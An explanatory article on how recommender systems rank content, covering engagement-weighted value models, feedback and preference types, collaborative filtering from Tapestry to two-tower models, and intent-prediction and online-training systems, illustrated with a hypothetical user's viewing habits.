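# Recommender systems: what users say they want and what systems infer

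## How a recommender system chooses what to show

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a particular user from a collection too large to browse. Such systems produce the feeds on Facebook and Instagram, the YouTube homepage, Spotify's playlists, Netflix's rows of films and Amazon's product suggestions. Users are unlikely to see items placed far down the order. Most of these systems learn what to show from engagement, meaning measurable behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes, comments and shares. People can also tell a platform what they want by rating a film, answering a survey or pressing a "Not interested" button, but their answers do not always match their behaviour.

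Ruth, a hypothetical user of a video app, wants to watch long history documentaries and would say so if asked. But late at night, when she is tired, she watches one short clip after another, so the app's records of her contain many clips and hardly any documentaries. Whether her feed opens with a clip or a documentary depends on which evidence the system uses and how much weight it gives each piece.

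### The four stages

Companies keep the details of their ranking software secret, but the general design is public. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) pieced it together in *How Platform Recommenders Work* from company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. They describe a pipeline with four stages: moderation, candidate generation, ranking and re-ranking.

Moderation removes items that the law or the platform's policies forbid. Automated filters check for things such as nudity, networks of fake accounts and misinformation about public health. They may remove an item entirely or flag it so that it ranks lower later. This stage usually removes the same items for everyone, while the later stages depend on the user.

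Candidate generation then cuts the remaining collection, which may contain millions of items, to some hundreds of plausible ones. Where people mainly see accounts they follow, the candidates are mostly those accounts' recent posts. Systems without followed accounts, such as those of Netflix and Google News, typically use a smaller version of the ranking model that is less accurate but needs less computation. According to Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system*, a public description updated in June 2026, a lightweight model picks about 700 posts from the accounts a person follows, and the system then scores about 500. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) read the code that X, formerly Twitter, released in 2025 and found that it gathers about 1,700 posts. If the small model learned mainly from Ruth's late nights, it may leave out nearly all of her documentaries at this stage, and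 the later stages cannot add them back.

Ranking gives every candidate a number, the ranking score, and sorts the candidates from highest to lowest.

Ranking treats each item separately, so the top of the list can fill up with near-copies, such as ten posts about the same political row. Re-ranking adjusts the list as a whole. YouTube has experimented with capping the number of similar videos in any stretch of the list. According to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, an article on a Russian technology news site (Antipov, 2026), X's settings of August 2026 progressively reduce the scores of further posts by the same author, down to a quarter of their original value. Another component then moves similar posts apart, which slightly lowers the total score. A different recommender system usually picks the advertisements shown between the items.

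Real pipelines are messier than this outline, with filtering both before and after scoring. Bekavac and Mayer traced how X's code handles a reply by an author with a paid checkmark when the viewer does not follow that author. The software drops the reply if it is more than 48 hours old, a duplicate, or something the viewer has already seen. It then adds further information, including a measure of how well the post fits the viewer's interests, and an external model predicts the viewer's chance of responding in each of 15 ways. A weighted sum of those predictions is the base score. The default settings multiply this score by 0.75 because the viewer does not follow the author and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, which leaves about 56 per cent of it. Finally, if X has switched on certain filters, the software can remove the post if X's language model, Grok, has labelled it as spam,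 gore, adult content or violence.

### The ranking score

For each candidate, the platform's models predict how this user would respond to it: the probability of a like, of a comment, of a share, the number of seconds spent looking. The models learn from records of past engagement, and accuracy is their only training goal. A formula then multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

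score = w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + … + wₙ × pₙ

Here each p is a prediction and each w is the weight that goes with it. Platforms often call this formula a value model. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline and Incremental*, a paper by Meta engineers, give the same weighted sum as the core of Instagram Feed's ranking. Thorburn and colleagues made up an example to show what one might look like, which Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, reproduces:

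Value = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × Pr(fake account) − 7 × Pr(low-quality news) − 10 × Pr(clickbait)

"Pr" stands for probability, and dwell time is the time a person spends looking at the item. The first four terms concern engagement. The last three are estimates about the item itself and lower its score, so platforms do not rank by engagement alone.

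Suppose Ruth opens the app near midnight, and the two candidates for the top place are a 40-second clip and a 50-minute documentary about the Hanseatic League. The formula gives no unit for dwell time, so this example uses minutes. The models estimate a one in twenty chance that she starts the documentary, and eight minutes of viewing if she does, so its expected dwell time is 0.4 minutes. Neither item comes from a fake account or a low-quality news site, so those two terms are zero.

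| Prediction | Weight | Clip | Clip's points | Documentary | Documentary's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Comment | 3 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Share | 10 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Dwell time (minutes) | 4 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.4 | 1.60 |
| Clickbait | −10 | 0.10 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| **Score** | | | **1.86** | | **1.77** |

The clip ranks first. If the weight on shares is lowered from 10 to 5 and nothing else changes, the clip's score falls by 0.30 to 1.56, the documentary's falls by 0.05 to 1.72, and the documentary ranks first. The same happens at any share weight below 8.2. The order changes even though Ruth's behavior and the predictions about her stay the same.

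In the settings that X published on 13 August 2026, a like has a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5 and a share by copied link 20, while "Not interested" has −43.2 and a report to the moderators −234. Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that a particular viewer will take that action, not the number of times the post has already been liked or reported. Antipov recounts that X's developers added this explanation to the code the day after publication. Some readers had concluded that a single report cancels 468 likes. On average, a report is more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If a viewer has a 10 per cent chance of liking a post and a 0.01 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of a like adds 0.05 to the score and the chance of a report subtracts about 0.023.

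Doubling a post's score does not necessarily double its audience. The code Twitter first published in 2023 multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* points out that the gain in reach could be smaller or larger than that, because reach also depends on how users react and how the system responds to their reactions.

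The same weight can also have different effects for different people. On Instagram Feed, Chen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.69 between the predicted chance of a like and the viewer's own past rate of liking. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two put everything in the same order.) Much of the prediction therefore reflects the viewer's habits rather than the post. Ruth hardly ever likes anything, so a 4 per cent chance that she will like the documentary may be unusually high for her, though it would be very low for someone who likes half of what they see. To account for this, Meta's engineers added terms, each with its own weight, for the amount by which a prediction exceeds some baseline: the viewer's usual rate, the post's usual rate, or a typical value among the current candidates. In live tests of six such terms, the formula with both the plain and the extra term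 did better than the formula with only one of them in 11 of 13 comparisons, though some of the differences were within the margin of error.

### Feedback and preferences

These predictions use two kinds of evidence. Explicit feedback is what a user deliberately tells the system, such as a rating, a survey answer or a written request. Ruth gives it when she rates a documentary five stars. Implicit feedback is behaviour that the platform records as evidence of preference, although the user did not offer it as such. When Ruth lets a clip run to the end, the app logs a completed view, even though she was not trying to tell it anything. Likes and shares are harder to classify. Thorburn and colleagues class them as explicit, and pressing a button is deliberate, but a person who sends a video to a friend does so to communicate with the friend rather than to give the platform feedback.

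In practice, recommender systems rely mostly on implicit feedback. Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*, which covers suggested posts from accounts the user does not follow, lists ten of the predictions used to rank posts. Eight are about behaviour, such as whether the user will scroll on, turn on the sound or open the author's profile. Another is a language model's estimate of how informative the post is. The last is the chance that the user would click "Interested" if the app asked. This comes closest to asking people what they want, but the system is still predicting their answer, and the inputs Meta lists are signals such as which posts the person has reshared and how often other viewers visited the author's profile.

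A person's preferences are distinct from the evidence about them, and the word "preference" covers at least three things. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what a person did. If Ruth watched forty clips and one documentary this week, an observer might infer that she prefers clips. A stated preference is one that a person expresses when asked or when giving an instruction, as when Ruth ticks "history" on a list of interests. A considered preference is what a person wants from the system after reflection and would stand by later. Looking back over a month of evenings, Ruth might decide that she wants documentaries on most nights and fifteen minutes of clips when she is worn out, and still think so a month later. This differs somewhat from the stated preference she gave in two seconds by ticking the list.

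Other authors use different terms for this distinction. Some write about reflective preferences, while Brown borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term "second-order desires", meaning people's desires about their own desires. Brown also observes that a viewer may pause on a video for twelve seconds only because their spouse was talking. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that recommender systems often treat observed actions as revealed preferences, and that researchers need to distinguish between behaviour, preference and value.

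### Who sets the weights

The models learn from users' behaviour, but the platform sets the weights. Sometimes staff choose weights that favour a particular kind of response, as YouTube has done with watch time. They may also revise the weights when the app's design changes, since a bigger like button attracts more likes and each like then means less. On some platforms, including Facebook, the weights differ from user to user.

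Large platforms settle most such choices by A/B tests. The company shows one version of the feed to a randomly chosen group of users and another version to a comparable group, then compares what the two groups do. Chen and colleagues explain that Instagram uses an automated search, which tries out combinations of weights on live traffic and looks for those that do best on a few company-wide measures. The main measure in their own tests is the number of sessions (separate visits to the app), which they consider the hardest to inflate just by re-ordering posts. Launches that Meta approved on this measure raised sessions by only 0.03 to 0.07 per cent, which is still worth having at Instagram's size.

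The search procedure finds good weights for a given measure, but people at the company choose the measure, and sometimes they accept a loss on one measure for a gain on another. For example, Meta added a term for the chance that a viewer taps "See more" to ask for more posts like a recommended one. The term raised a measure of interest in posts from unfollowed accounts by 0.63 per cent and reduced time spent in the feed by 0.118 per cent, and Meta kept it. No experiment could have shown that this exchange was a good one, so people had to make that judgment.

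Platforms also change these decisions, often out of public view. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a simulation study of X, uses weights from an earlier version of the platform's published ranking code, which gave a reply 13.5 and a like 0.5, a ratio of 27 to 1. The code that X released in 2025 set all 30 weights to a default of zero, so Bekavac and Mayer could not tell from it which behaviour the company was rewarding. By August 2026 the ratio of reply to like was 10 to 1. The weights may have changed again since then. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, an X user who goes through each release with the help of an AI model, reports that the weight on "Not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in early December.

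The same mathematics works if users set the weights instead of the platform. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a feed in which a language model rates how strongly each post expresses each of 19 human values, and each user gives every value a weight between −1 and 1. A post that scores 6 for "Caring" gains 6 points for a user who gives that value a weight of 1 and loses 6 for a user who gives it −1. A user's written request could be another term in the sum. Usually, though, the platform sets the weights, and it counts Ruth's late-night return to the app as a success for whichever weights brought her back, whether or not she was glad of it the next morning. Any feed therefore raises the questions of whose judgement its weights reflect and what it would take for them to reflect the user's considered judgement.

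## Recommending from the behaviour of many users

Most of the predictions in a ranking score come from records of what other people did. Collaborative filtering means predicting what one user will like from the recorded behaviour or ratings of many users. In its pure form it needs no description of the items, so a system can recommend the Hanseatic League documentary to Ruth without data on what the film is about, as long as enough other people have watched or rated it.

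### Tapestry and GroupLens

The term "collaborative filtering" comes from Tapestry, an experimental mail system at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. *Using Collaborative Filtering to Weave an Information Tapestry* (Goldberg, Nichols and colleagues, 1992) describes a system for people who received more electronic mail and newsgroup posts than they could read. Readers could attach notes to documents, for example to mark a message as interesting, and other people's filters could search those notes. Filters could also draw on ordinary behaviour, such as replying to a message. Someone with no time for a busy Unix newsgroup could ask for every message that Smith, Jones or O'Brien had replied to, knowing that those three read everything and answered the better posts. Users chose whose judgement to rely on, but they had to know their colleagues' reading habits and set up the filters themselves.

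*GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994) describes a system that used readers' ratings to predict how much each of them would like a Usenet article. Usenet was a worldwide collection of more than 8,000 discussion groups whose readers mostly did not know one another. Readers rated articles from 1 to 5 under a pseudonym. A server compared each reader's past ratings with everyone else's and gave more weight to people who had agreed with that reader before, on the premise that they would probably agree again. Readers did not need to know whose opinions had shaped a prediction. The software also recorded how long people spent on each article, but the servers did not use these times. In a later trial, Miller, Riedl and Konstan ran an improved version for seven weeks with 250 users and more than 20,000 articles.

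An earlier study counted against the premise, as it had found very small correlations between five people's preferences for newswire stories. Resnick and colleagues answered that a larger group might contain better-matched pairs, and that two people may agree about technical articles but not about jokes. GroupLens therefore kept a separate table of ratings for each newsgroup.

### Predicting a missing rating by hand

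Suppose Ruth and three other users have rated four programmes from 1 to 5, and the other three have also rated a documentary Ruth has not seen.

| Programme | Ruth | Amir | Bea | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castles (documentary) | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Prank clips | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Railways (documentary) | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Dance clips | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| The Silk Road (documentary) | ? | 5 | 2 | 4 |

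The usual measure of similarity is the correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 (complete disagreement) to +1 (complete agreement):

similarity(a, b) = Σ (aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √[Σ (aᵢ − ā)² × Σ (bᵢ − b̄)²]

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the two users' ratings of programme i, ā and b̄ are their average ratings, and the sums run over the programmes that both have rated. Everyone in the table averages 3 on the first four programmes. Ruth's ratings differ from her average by +2, −2, +1 and −1, and Amir's differ from his by +1, −1, +2 and −2. For each programme, the product of their two differences is 2, so the products add up to 8. Each person's squared differences add up to 10, so the similarity is 8 / √(10 × 10) = 0.8. The same steps give −0.6 for Bea and 0 for Carl.

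The prediction starts from Ruth's average and adds the others' deviations from their own averages, weighted by similarity:

3 + [0.8 × (5 − 3) + (−0.6) × (2 − 3) + 0 × (4 − 3)] / (0.8 + 0.6 + 0) ≈ 4.6

Bea's low rating raises the prediction, because she and Ruth tend to disagree. A user who misread the scale and gave 1 to favourites would be equally useful. Carl's opinion has no effect. The prediction would still be 4.6 if the table left out the names of the programmes.

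Methods of this kind are called neighbourhood methods, and many systems apply them to items instead of people. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, give the example of *Saving Private Ryan*, whose neighbours might include other war films and other films with Tom Hanks. To predict Ruth's rating of it, the system averages her ratings of the neighbours she has already rated, giving more weight to the more similar films. Hu, Koren and Volinsky (2008), in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, write that the item version handles large numbers of users better and is often more accurate. Its recommendations are also easier to explain, because people know the films they liked before but don't know the users the system considers similar to them. Engineers still develop the item version, and *PI2I* (2026) presents a personalised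 form for candidate generation.

### Matrix factorisation

Real tables of ratings are nearly empty. In 2006 Netflix released more than 100 million ratings by about 500,000 customers of some 17,000 films and offered a million dollars to the first team to reduce its prediction error by 10 per cent. Those ratings fill just over 1 per cent of the possible cells, so two customers may have hardly any films in common. Matrix factorisation, which Koren and colleagues found to be the most popular approach among the leading teams, avoids comparing customers directly. It gives every user and every film an embedding, a list of perhaps 20 to 100 numbers, and predicts a rating from the two lists:

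predicted rating = μ + bᵢ + bᵤ + qᵢ · pᵤ

Here μ is the average of all ratings, bᵢ is how much higher than average film i is usually rated, and bᵤ is how much higher than average user u usually rates films. The last term multiplies each number in the film's list qᵢ by the matching number in the user's list pᵤ and adds up the results. In Koren and colleagues' example, the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 more, and a critical viewer named Joe gives 0.3 less than most people, so the prediction before the last term is 3.9. If Joe's list were, say, (0.5, −1.0) and *Titanic*'s were (0.6, 0.8), the last term would be 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5, and the prediction would fall to 3.4.

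The system finds all these numbers by minimising its error on the ratings it has:

minimise Σ (actual rating − predicted rating)² + λ (|pᵤ|² + |qᵢ|² + bᵤ² + bᵢ²)

The λ term penalises large numbers so that the model does not fit chance patterns in the data. One common procedure goes through the ratings one at a time. If Joe gives *Titanic* 3 stars, the error is −0.4, so the procedure shifts his numbers and the film's slightly to lower the prediction. Another holds the films' numbers fixed while it solves for the users', then does the reverse, and repeats.

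People can often read a meaning into the numbers afterwards, though nobody tells the system what they should mean. In the Netflix data, the first number separated lowbrow comedies and horror films from serious dramas with strong female leads, and the second separated quirky independent films from formulaic mainstream ones. *Annie Hall* and *Citizen Kane* had similar values for these two numbers but different values for the third.

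The gains in accuracy were modest. Netflix's own system had a root-mean-square error of 0.95 stars, and the prize required 0.86, which is still a large error on a five-star scale. Much of what the models predicted came from the b terms, which reflect that some films please most people and some people rate everything highly.

### From ratings to behaviour

Many services have few ratings or none. Hu and colleagues were building a recommender for a digital television service that could not ask its viewers anything, so they used records of what about 300,000 set-top boxes were tuned to over four weeks. They let r stand for the amount of a programme that a household watched, so that r = 0.7 means 70 per cent of it and r = 2 means two full viewings. They then split r into two quantities:

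p = 1 if r > 0, and p = 0 if r = 0

c = 1 + α × r

The binary preference p records only whether the household watched any of the programme. The confidence c measures how strongly the model should hold to that guess, and α = 40 worked well. A programme that the household never watched has p = 0 with a confidence of 1, and one full viewing gives p = 1 with a confidence of 41. The model again learns a list of numbers x for each household and y for each programme, but now each error counts in proportion to the confidence:

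minimise Σ c (p − x · y)² + λ (Σ |x|² + Σ |y|²)

The first sum covers every pair of household and programme, about 5 billion in all, of which only 32 million had any viewing. The pairs with no viewing have to be included, because otherwise every example would be positive. Each of them is given little weight, since a household may have skipped a programme for many reasons other than dislike.

Hu and colleagues tested the model on the following week's viewing. They left out programmes that a household had already watched during the four weeks, which are easy to predict. They then measured where the other programmes the household watched ranked in its personal list, from 0 per cent at the top to 100 per cent at the bottom. In their main tests they used a logarithmic version of the confidence formula, because a recorder left running can log hundreds of viewings.

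| Method | Average position of programmes later watched |
|---|---|
| Random order | 50% |
| Most popular first, same list for everyone | 16.5% |
| Factorising r directly | 13.4% |
| Item neighbourhoods | 10.7% |
| Factorising p without confidence | 10.5% |
| Factorising p with confidence | 8.6% |

The three factorisation results use lists of 100 numbers. Treating viewing time as a direct measure of liking did worse than the older neighbourhood method, while splitting it into preference and confidence did best. However, ranking by popularity alone achieves most of the improvement over random order.

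The move to implicit feedback gave recommender systems much more data. Volkovs and Yu, in *Effective Latent Models for Binary Feedback in Recommender Systems*, point out that companies can often collect implicit feedback at lower cost and in much larger quantities than explicit preferences. The Netflix set contains about 200 ratings per customer, while the set-top boxes recorded more than 100 programmes per household in four weeks without anyone having to rate them.

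A one-star rating is evidence against a film, but p = 0 does not distinguish a viewer who hates a programme from one who has never heard of it. Behavioural data also leaves out people's reasons for buying or watching. People buy presents for others, stay on a channel after their programme ends and fall asleep in front of the television. Hu and colleagues corrected for some of this by halving the value of the third programme in a row on one channel and cutting the fifth by 99 per cent. Such corrections cannot turn frequency into a measure of how strongly someone likes something, since a person may watch a favourite film once and a series they mildly enjoy every week.

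In the ratings table, Ruth gave the prank clips 1 star, her lowest rating. If she has nevertheless let forty of them play through, and the app treats the series as one item, then p = 1 and the confidence is 1 + 40 × 40 = 1,601. The castle documentary, which she gave 5 stars and watched once, also has p = 1, but with a confidence of 41. When the model is fitted, an error on the prank clips therefore counts about 39 times as much as an error of the same size on the documentary.

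### Two-tower models

Matrix factorisation learns a separate list of numbers for each user and item in its table, so it has none for a video that someone uploaded this morning. A two-tower model computes the lists instead. One neural network, the user tower, turns data about the user into an embedding. Another, the item tower, does the same with data about the item, and the score is again a product of the two:

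s(u, i) = f(user data) · g(item data)

The training data are still records of what many people did. *BACH* (2026) gives the standard form, in which the model turns scores into probabilities:

P(i | u) = exp(s(u, i) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(u, j) / τ)

The constant τ controls how strongly differences in score affect the probabilities. Training raises the probability of the item the user chose relative to the other items j in the sum. Summing over the whole catalogue would usually take too long, so engineers compare the chosen item with items that other users chose and some picked at random. These serve as negative examples even if the user has never come across them, so, as with p = 0, the user may not know about the item rather than dislike it.

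The design is popular because it takes little computation to run. The system computes and stores the item embeddings in advance. When Ruth opens the app, the user tower runs once, and a fast approximate search finds the items whose embeddings best match hers. A single network that took user and item together would have to run once for every candidate. The drawback, according to *A Learnable Fully Interacted Two-Tower Model for Pre-Ranking System* (2025), is that the two sides interact only in the final multiplication. The user tower therefore has to summarise Ruth's history without any information about the item being scored.

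*Lessons Learned Addressing Dataset Bias in Model-Based Candidate Generation at Twitter* (2021) recounts how YouTube's engineers used the design to place users and videos in a common space. The design is still widely used for candidate generation. *CS3* (2026) describes live tests on services where a two-tower model supplied the largest pool of candidates for the later stages. In *Tokenizing Numerical and Embedding Features for LLM RecSys* (2026), both towers are language models, which can read an item's title and description as well as the user's history. This makes the system partly content-based, so it can give a new documentary a sensible embedding before anyone has watched it.

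### A position among other users

All these methods represent a person by a position relative to other people and to items, and that position usually changes slowly. Koren and colleagues let the numbers that represent a user vary with time, giving the example of a fan of psychological thrillers who becomes a fan of crime dramas a year later. Models that process a user's latest actions in sequence are meant to capture more immediate interests.

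The position also comes without reasons, although Hu and colleagues found a way to break a prediction down into contributions from past viewing. For one viewer, the five shows that contributed most to a recommendation of *Spider-Man* were mostly superhero series and other cartoons, and together they made up 40 per cent of the total. The breakdown shows which viewing led to the recommendation, but not whether the viewer watched those cartoons for pleasure or to keep a child quiet.

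Some philosophers see a moral problem in judging a person from the record of a group. Insurers reason actuarially like this when they charge every 23-year-old male driver the same premium. Brown says recommender systems do too: if users with some property engaged with a kind of content, another user with that property probably will as well. The philosopher Casey Doyle, whose paper "Listening to Algorithms" Brown discusses, objects to reasoning about minds in this way because what a person believes, wants and intends is up to that person. His example is the Amazon Halo, a wristband that estimated its wearer's emotions from tone of voice. Someone who announces "I'm angry" only because the band reported it is relying on the band instead of making up their own mind. Doyle compares this with courts' use of statistical predictions about defendants, where critics fear "guilt by membership in a reference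 class".

Brown replies that people can learn from such evidence without deferring to it. He imagines Hao, a bisexual man in a long marriage to a woman, who notices how much LGBTQ+ content is in his feed and begins to wonder what his bisexuality means to him. Brown also cites a BBC journalist, Ellie House, who realised she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept suggesting series and playlists with lesbian or bisexual themes. In both cases, the recommendations raised a question that the person answered for themselves. Doyle's objection about self-knowledge applies only to pure deference, so the two positions are closer than they first appear. Brown adds, following the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, that learning from similar people is often rational. For example, someone deciding whether to have a child may sensibly ask how people with similar lives and personalities have found parenthood.

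Users cannot tell which group they have been compared with, which weakens this reply. Hao may see LGBTQ+ posts because he lives in the Castro, a San Francisco neighbourhood with many LGBTQ+ residents, and not because he behaves like particular other users. In 2018 some Black viewers reported that Netflix seemed to be choosing films for them by race. Brown regards this as a side effect of optimising for engagement, which relies on whatever groupings predict well, including ones that have no name. Being told that "users like you" watched something therefore teaches Hao very little unless he is also told how they are like him. *Epistemic media and critical knowledge about the self*, which draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, is more sceptical than Brown and argues that digital platforms, unlike earlier media through which people came to know themselves, exclude self-reflection. That fits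 Hao's case in one respect, since he had to do all the reflecting himself.

Brown's reply also concerns only what users do with recommendations. Doyle's complaint extends to reasoning about another person's mind, which the platform does whenever it orders a feed. A poor film suggestion matters far less than a prison sentence, but Ruth has no chance to object before the system acts on its guess about her.

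### Where the method fails

A model cannot assign a position to a user with no history, which researchers call the cold start problem. Four people who tried an early version of GroupLens found its predictions useful only after a start-up period, and Hu and colleagues' results were clearly worse for households with almost no viewing on record. Koren and colleagues suggest filling the gap with other data, such as browsing history, gender, age group, postcode and income level. The model represents each attribute as a list of numbers and adds it to the user's own list. For someone who has just signed up, the prediction may rest on those attributes alone.

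Recommender systems can favour popular items more than their merits justify. Hu and colleagues' model was far better at predicting who would watch popular programmes than who would watch obscure ones. Part of the cause can be the way scores are calculated. The product of two embeddings equals the length of one, times the length of the other, times a measure of how closely their directions agree. For a user whose embedding has length 1, an item with length 2 and agreement 0.6 scores 1.2, while a better match with length 1 and agreement 0.9 scores only 0.9. *Orthogonal Norm Growth in Two-Tower Retrieval* (2026) cites research which found that popular items tend to have longer embeddings. Engineers can remove this effect by setting every length to 1, as *BACH* does, but popularity bias also comes from the data and from how companies evaluate their models.

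One of those causes is that people can choose only what they see. Lerman describes the MusicLab experiment, in which participants rated songs by unknown artists on a site that listed the songs by number of earlier downloads. A few songs came to dominate, but they varied widely between identical copies of the site. A song's quality, as measured in a control group, predicted its popularity poorly. Everyone using the same copy saw the same list, so the experiment shows how popularity affects a shared ranking but does not measure its effect on a personalised one. Resnick and colleagues had foreseen a similar problem in GroupLens, where people might never open an article they would have loved if its first few readers rated it poorly.

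People with unusual tastes have few close neighbours, but the neighbourhood formula's predictions don't show this. If Amir's similarity to Ruth were 0.08 instead of 0.8, and Bea's −0.06 instead of −0.6, the prediction would still be 4.6, because the formula divides by the total of the similarities. Yet Amir's and Bea's ratings would then be very weak evidence of what Ruth likes.

Shared accounts cause a different kind of error. Hu and colleagues expected better predictions for households that watched more, as they had seen with ratings, but found little difference beyond the lightest viewers. They thought this was probably because heavy viewing often comes from several people sharing one television. If Ruth's viewing would put her at +1 on some factor and her nephew's would put him at −1, their joint account may score near 0, as if the household had no preference either way. Ruth's viewing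 alone can have the same effect, because her early-evening documentaries and her midnight clips go into a single list of numbers. Hu and colleagues proposed adding the time of day to their model, because people watch different kinds of programme at different hours.

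## Inferring what a user wants or feels at the moment

Other models estimate Ruth's momentary state, meaning her current purpose, interest or mood, from her recent behaviour and from circumstances such as the time of day. This state affects whether she wants a documentary or a clip tonight, which a single position among all users does not show. A long-run average also misses short-lived interests. For example, someone who never watches horror films alone may want one tonight because friends are visiting, and someone shopping for a camping trip may have no interest in tents a week later.

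### Predicting intent at Netflix

Netflix engineers built a model that predicts what kind of viewing a person is about to do, then uses that prediction to choose a title. Because the company cannot observe intent, *IntentRec* (Oh and Feng, 2024) uses four properties of the next viewing as proxies. These are the action type, the genre, whether the title is a film or a series, and how long ago it came out. Netflix's rules sort every interaction into one of 11 action types, such as continuing a series or discovering something new.

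The model works in four steps:

1. It turns each past interaction into a list of numbers describing the title and the viewing. A second list summarises what the person did in the preceding week. The engineers chose a fixed length of time over a fixed number of titles because ten titles may be one person's weekend and another person's winter.
2. The intent encoder reads the sequence and produces probabilities for each proxy. It is a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most chatbots. For Ruth it might give 0.7 to continuing a series and 0.3 to starting something new.
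3. The model merges the four predictions into one intent embedding.
4. The item predictor, which is another Transformer, takes this embedding together with the lists from step 1 and gives every title a probability of being the next one watched.

The merging in step 3 is a weighted sum:

Z = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + a₄v₄

Each v is one proxy's probabilities, converted to a list of standard length. The weights a add up to 1 and differ between viewers. For a viewer whose history was mostly fantasy, such as *Teen Wolf* and *Harry Potter*, the weight on genre was 0.52.

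Training adjusts both Transformers together to minimise a combined error:

total error = error on the next title + λ × (sum of the errors on the four proxies)

A larger λ gives more weight in training to predicting the intent correctly. Long viewings also count for more than short ones, because Oh and Feng consider them more valuable to the business. If Ruth leaves a series running for three hours, that viewing affects the model more than the 50-minute documentary she would have been happier to watch.

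Oh and Feng tested the model on past Netflix data by checking how well it predicted what people watched next. They compared it with TransAct, a Pinterest model that the Netflix team adapted to predict titles. They give only relative results and do not name the accuracy measure.

| Model | Next-title accuracy relative to TransAct |
|---|---|
| Standard Transformer with added intent predictions | −17.5% |
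| Netflix production model without intent predictions | −0.8% |
| TransAct | 0 |
| IntentRec | +7.4% |

The engineers also tested parts of the model separately to find where the gain came from. Predicting intent without using the result to predict titles hardly changed the accuracy for titles. Passing the predicted intent to a separate item predictor raised accuracy by 4.5 per cent, and adding the summary of the past week brought the total gain to 8.3 per cent. A one-month window raised the gain to 8.6 per cent, but they kept the week for business reasons and for consistency with company policy. A viewer's "short-term" interest in this system therefore covers seven days, which would include both Ruth's documentaries and her clips.

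Any one of the four proxies gave most of the benefit. Versions with a single proxy beat the model without intent predictions by 6.5 to 7.7 per cent, compared with 8.4 per cent for all four. Action type helped most. But all these versions also had the summary of recent viewing, so the figures do not show how much the proxies would help without it.

The intent embedding also seems to capture lasting habits, not just what a viewer wants at the moment. When Oh and Feng sorted viewers into ten groups by their embeddings, the groups included people who rewatch favourites and enthusiasts for anime and children's programmes.

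They also consider what happens if the model predicts a film and the viewer watches a series instead. They explain that preferences can shift suddenly, so a person may set out to watch a film and get "drawn to the latest TV show". In training, the series counts as the right answer, so the model cannot distinguish someone who changed their mind from someone who got distracted and later wished they had watched the film.

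### Whether intent models beat simpler ones

Claims of progress in this field deserve some caution. In *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models*, Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025) searched for recent models that infer hidden intents from behaviour and found 13 in leading journals and conferences that fitted their criteria. They could run the code of only five, which they compared with carefully tuned older methods, including neighbourhood methods.

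At least one older method consistently beat each of the five intent models. On data from Gowalla, a social network where people shared their locations, a 2024 model called BIGCF placed 20.6 per cent of the items users later chose in its top 20, while a simple method that follows short chains of links between users and items placed 24.5 per cent. Another intent model, KGIN, took more than 32 hours to train on a fashion dataset, while the item-neighbourhood method needed under three minutes of preparation and was more accurate.

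The original papers had mostly compared their models with other neural networks, often without tuning those networks properly. Several used the same embedding length for every model, although the best length differs between models. Shehzad and colleagues found that, in one dataset, items from the training data had leaked into the test data for 17,290 of 23,566 users.

The study does not cover IntentRec because it left out models that work on sequences of actions and models with predefined intents, and IntentRec is both. Still, Oh and Feng compared IntentRec only with neural models, and their data belong to Netflix, so outsiders cannot check how a well-tuned simple method would have done. Shehzad and colleagues object to the weak comparisons researchers used to claim progress. They do not dismiss the idea of adapting to intent, and they cite a field study in online shopping as evidence of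 its value.

### Updating the model while people use it

IntentRec's engineers planned to retrain the model regularly, perhaps every week, and left real-time updates of its embeddings to future work. A platform can react faster by feeding a person's latest actions into a model without retraining it, or by continually retraining the model as new data arrive, which is called online training.

In *Monolith*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022) describe an early large system of this kind at ByteDance, which created TikTok. They say the system was used in BytePlus Recommend, a product ByteDance sells to other businesses. They built it because, in their view, a person's interests can change from one minute to the next, whereas language and visual patterns barely change in centuries.

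When a user clicks on something, Monolith matches the click with a record of what the system knew when it showed the item. A training server uses the pair to adjust the embeddings involved. About once a minute, the system copies the embeddings that have changed to the servers that answer users' requests. If 100,000 embeddings of 1,024 numbers each change in a minute, the system copies about 400 megabytes instead of the whole model, which is several terabytes. The rest of the network changes more slowly, so the system copies it once a day, when traffic is low.

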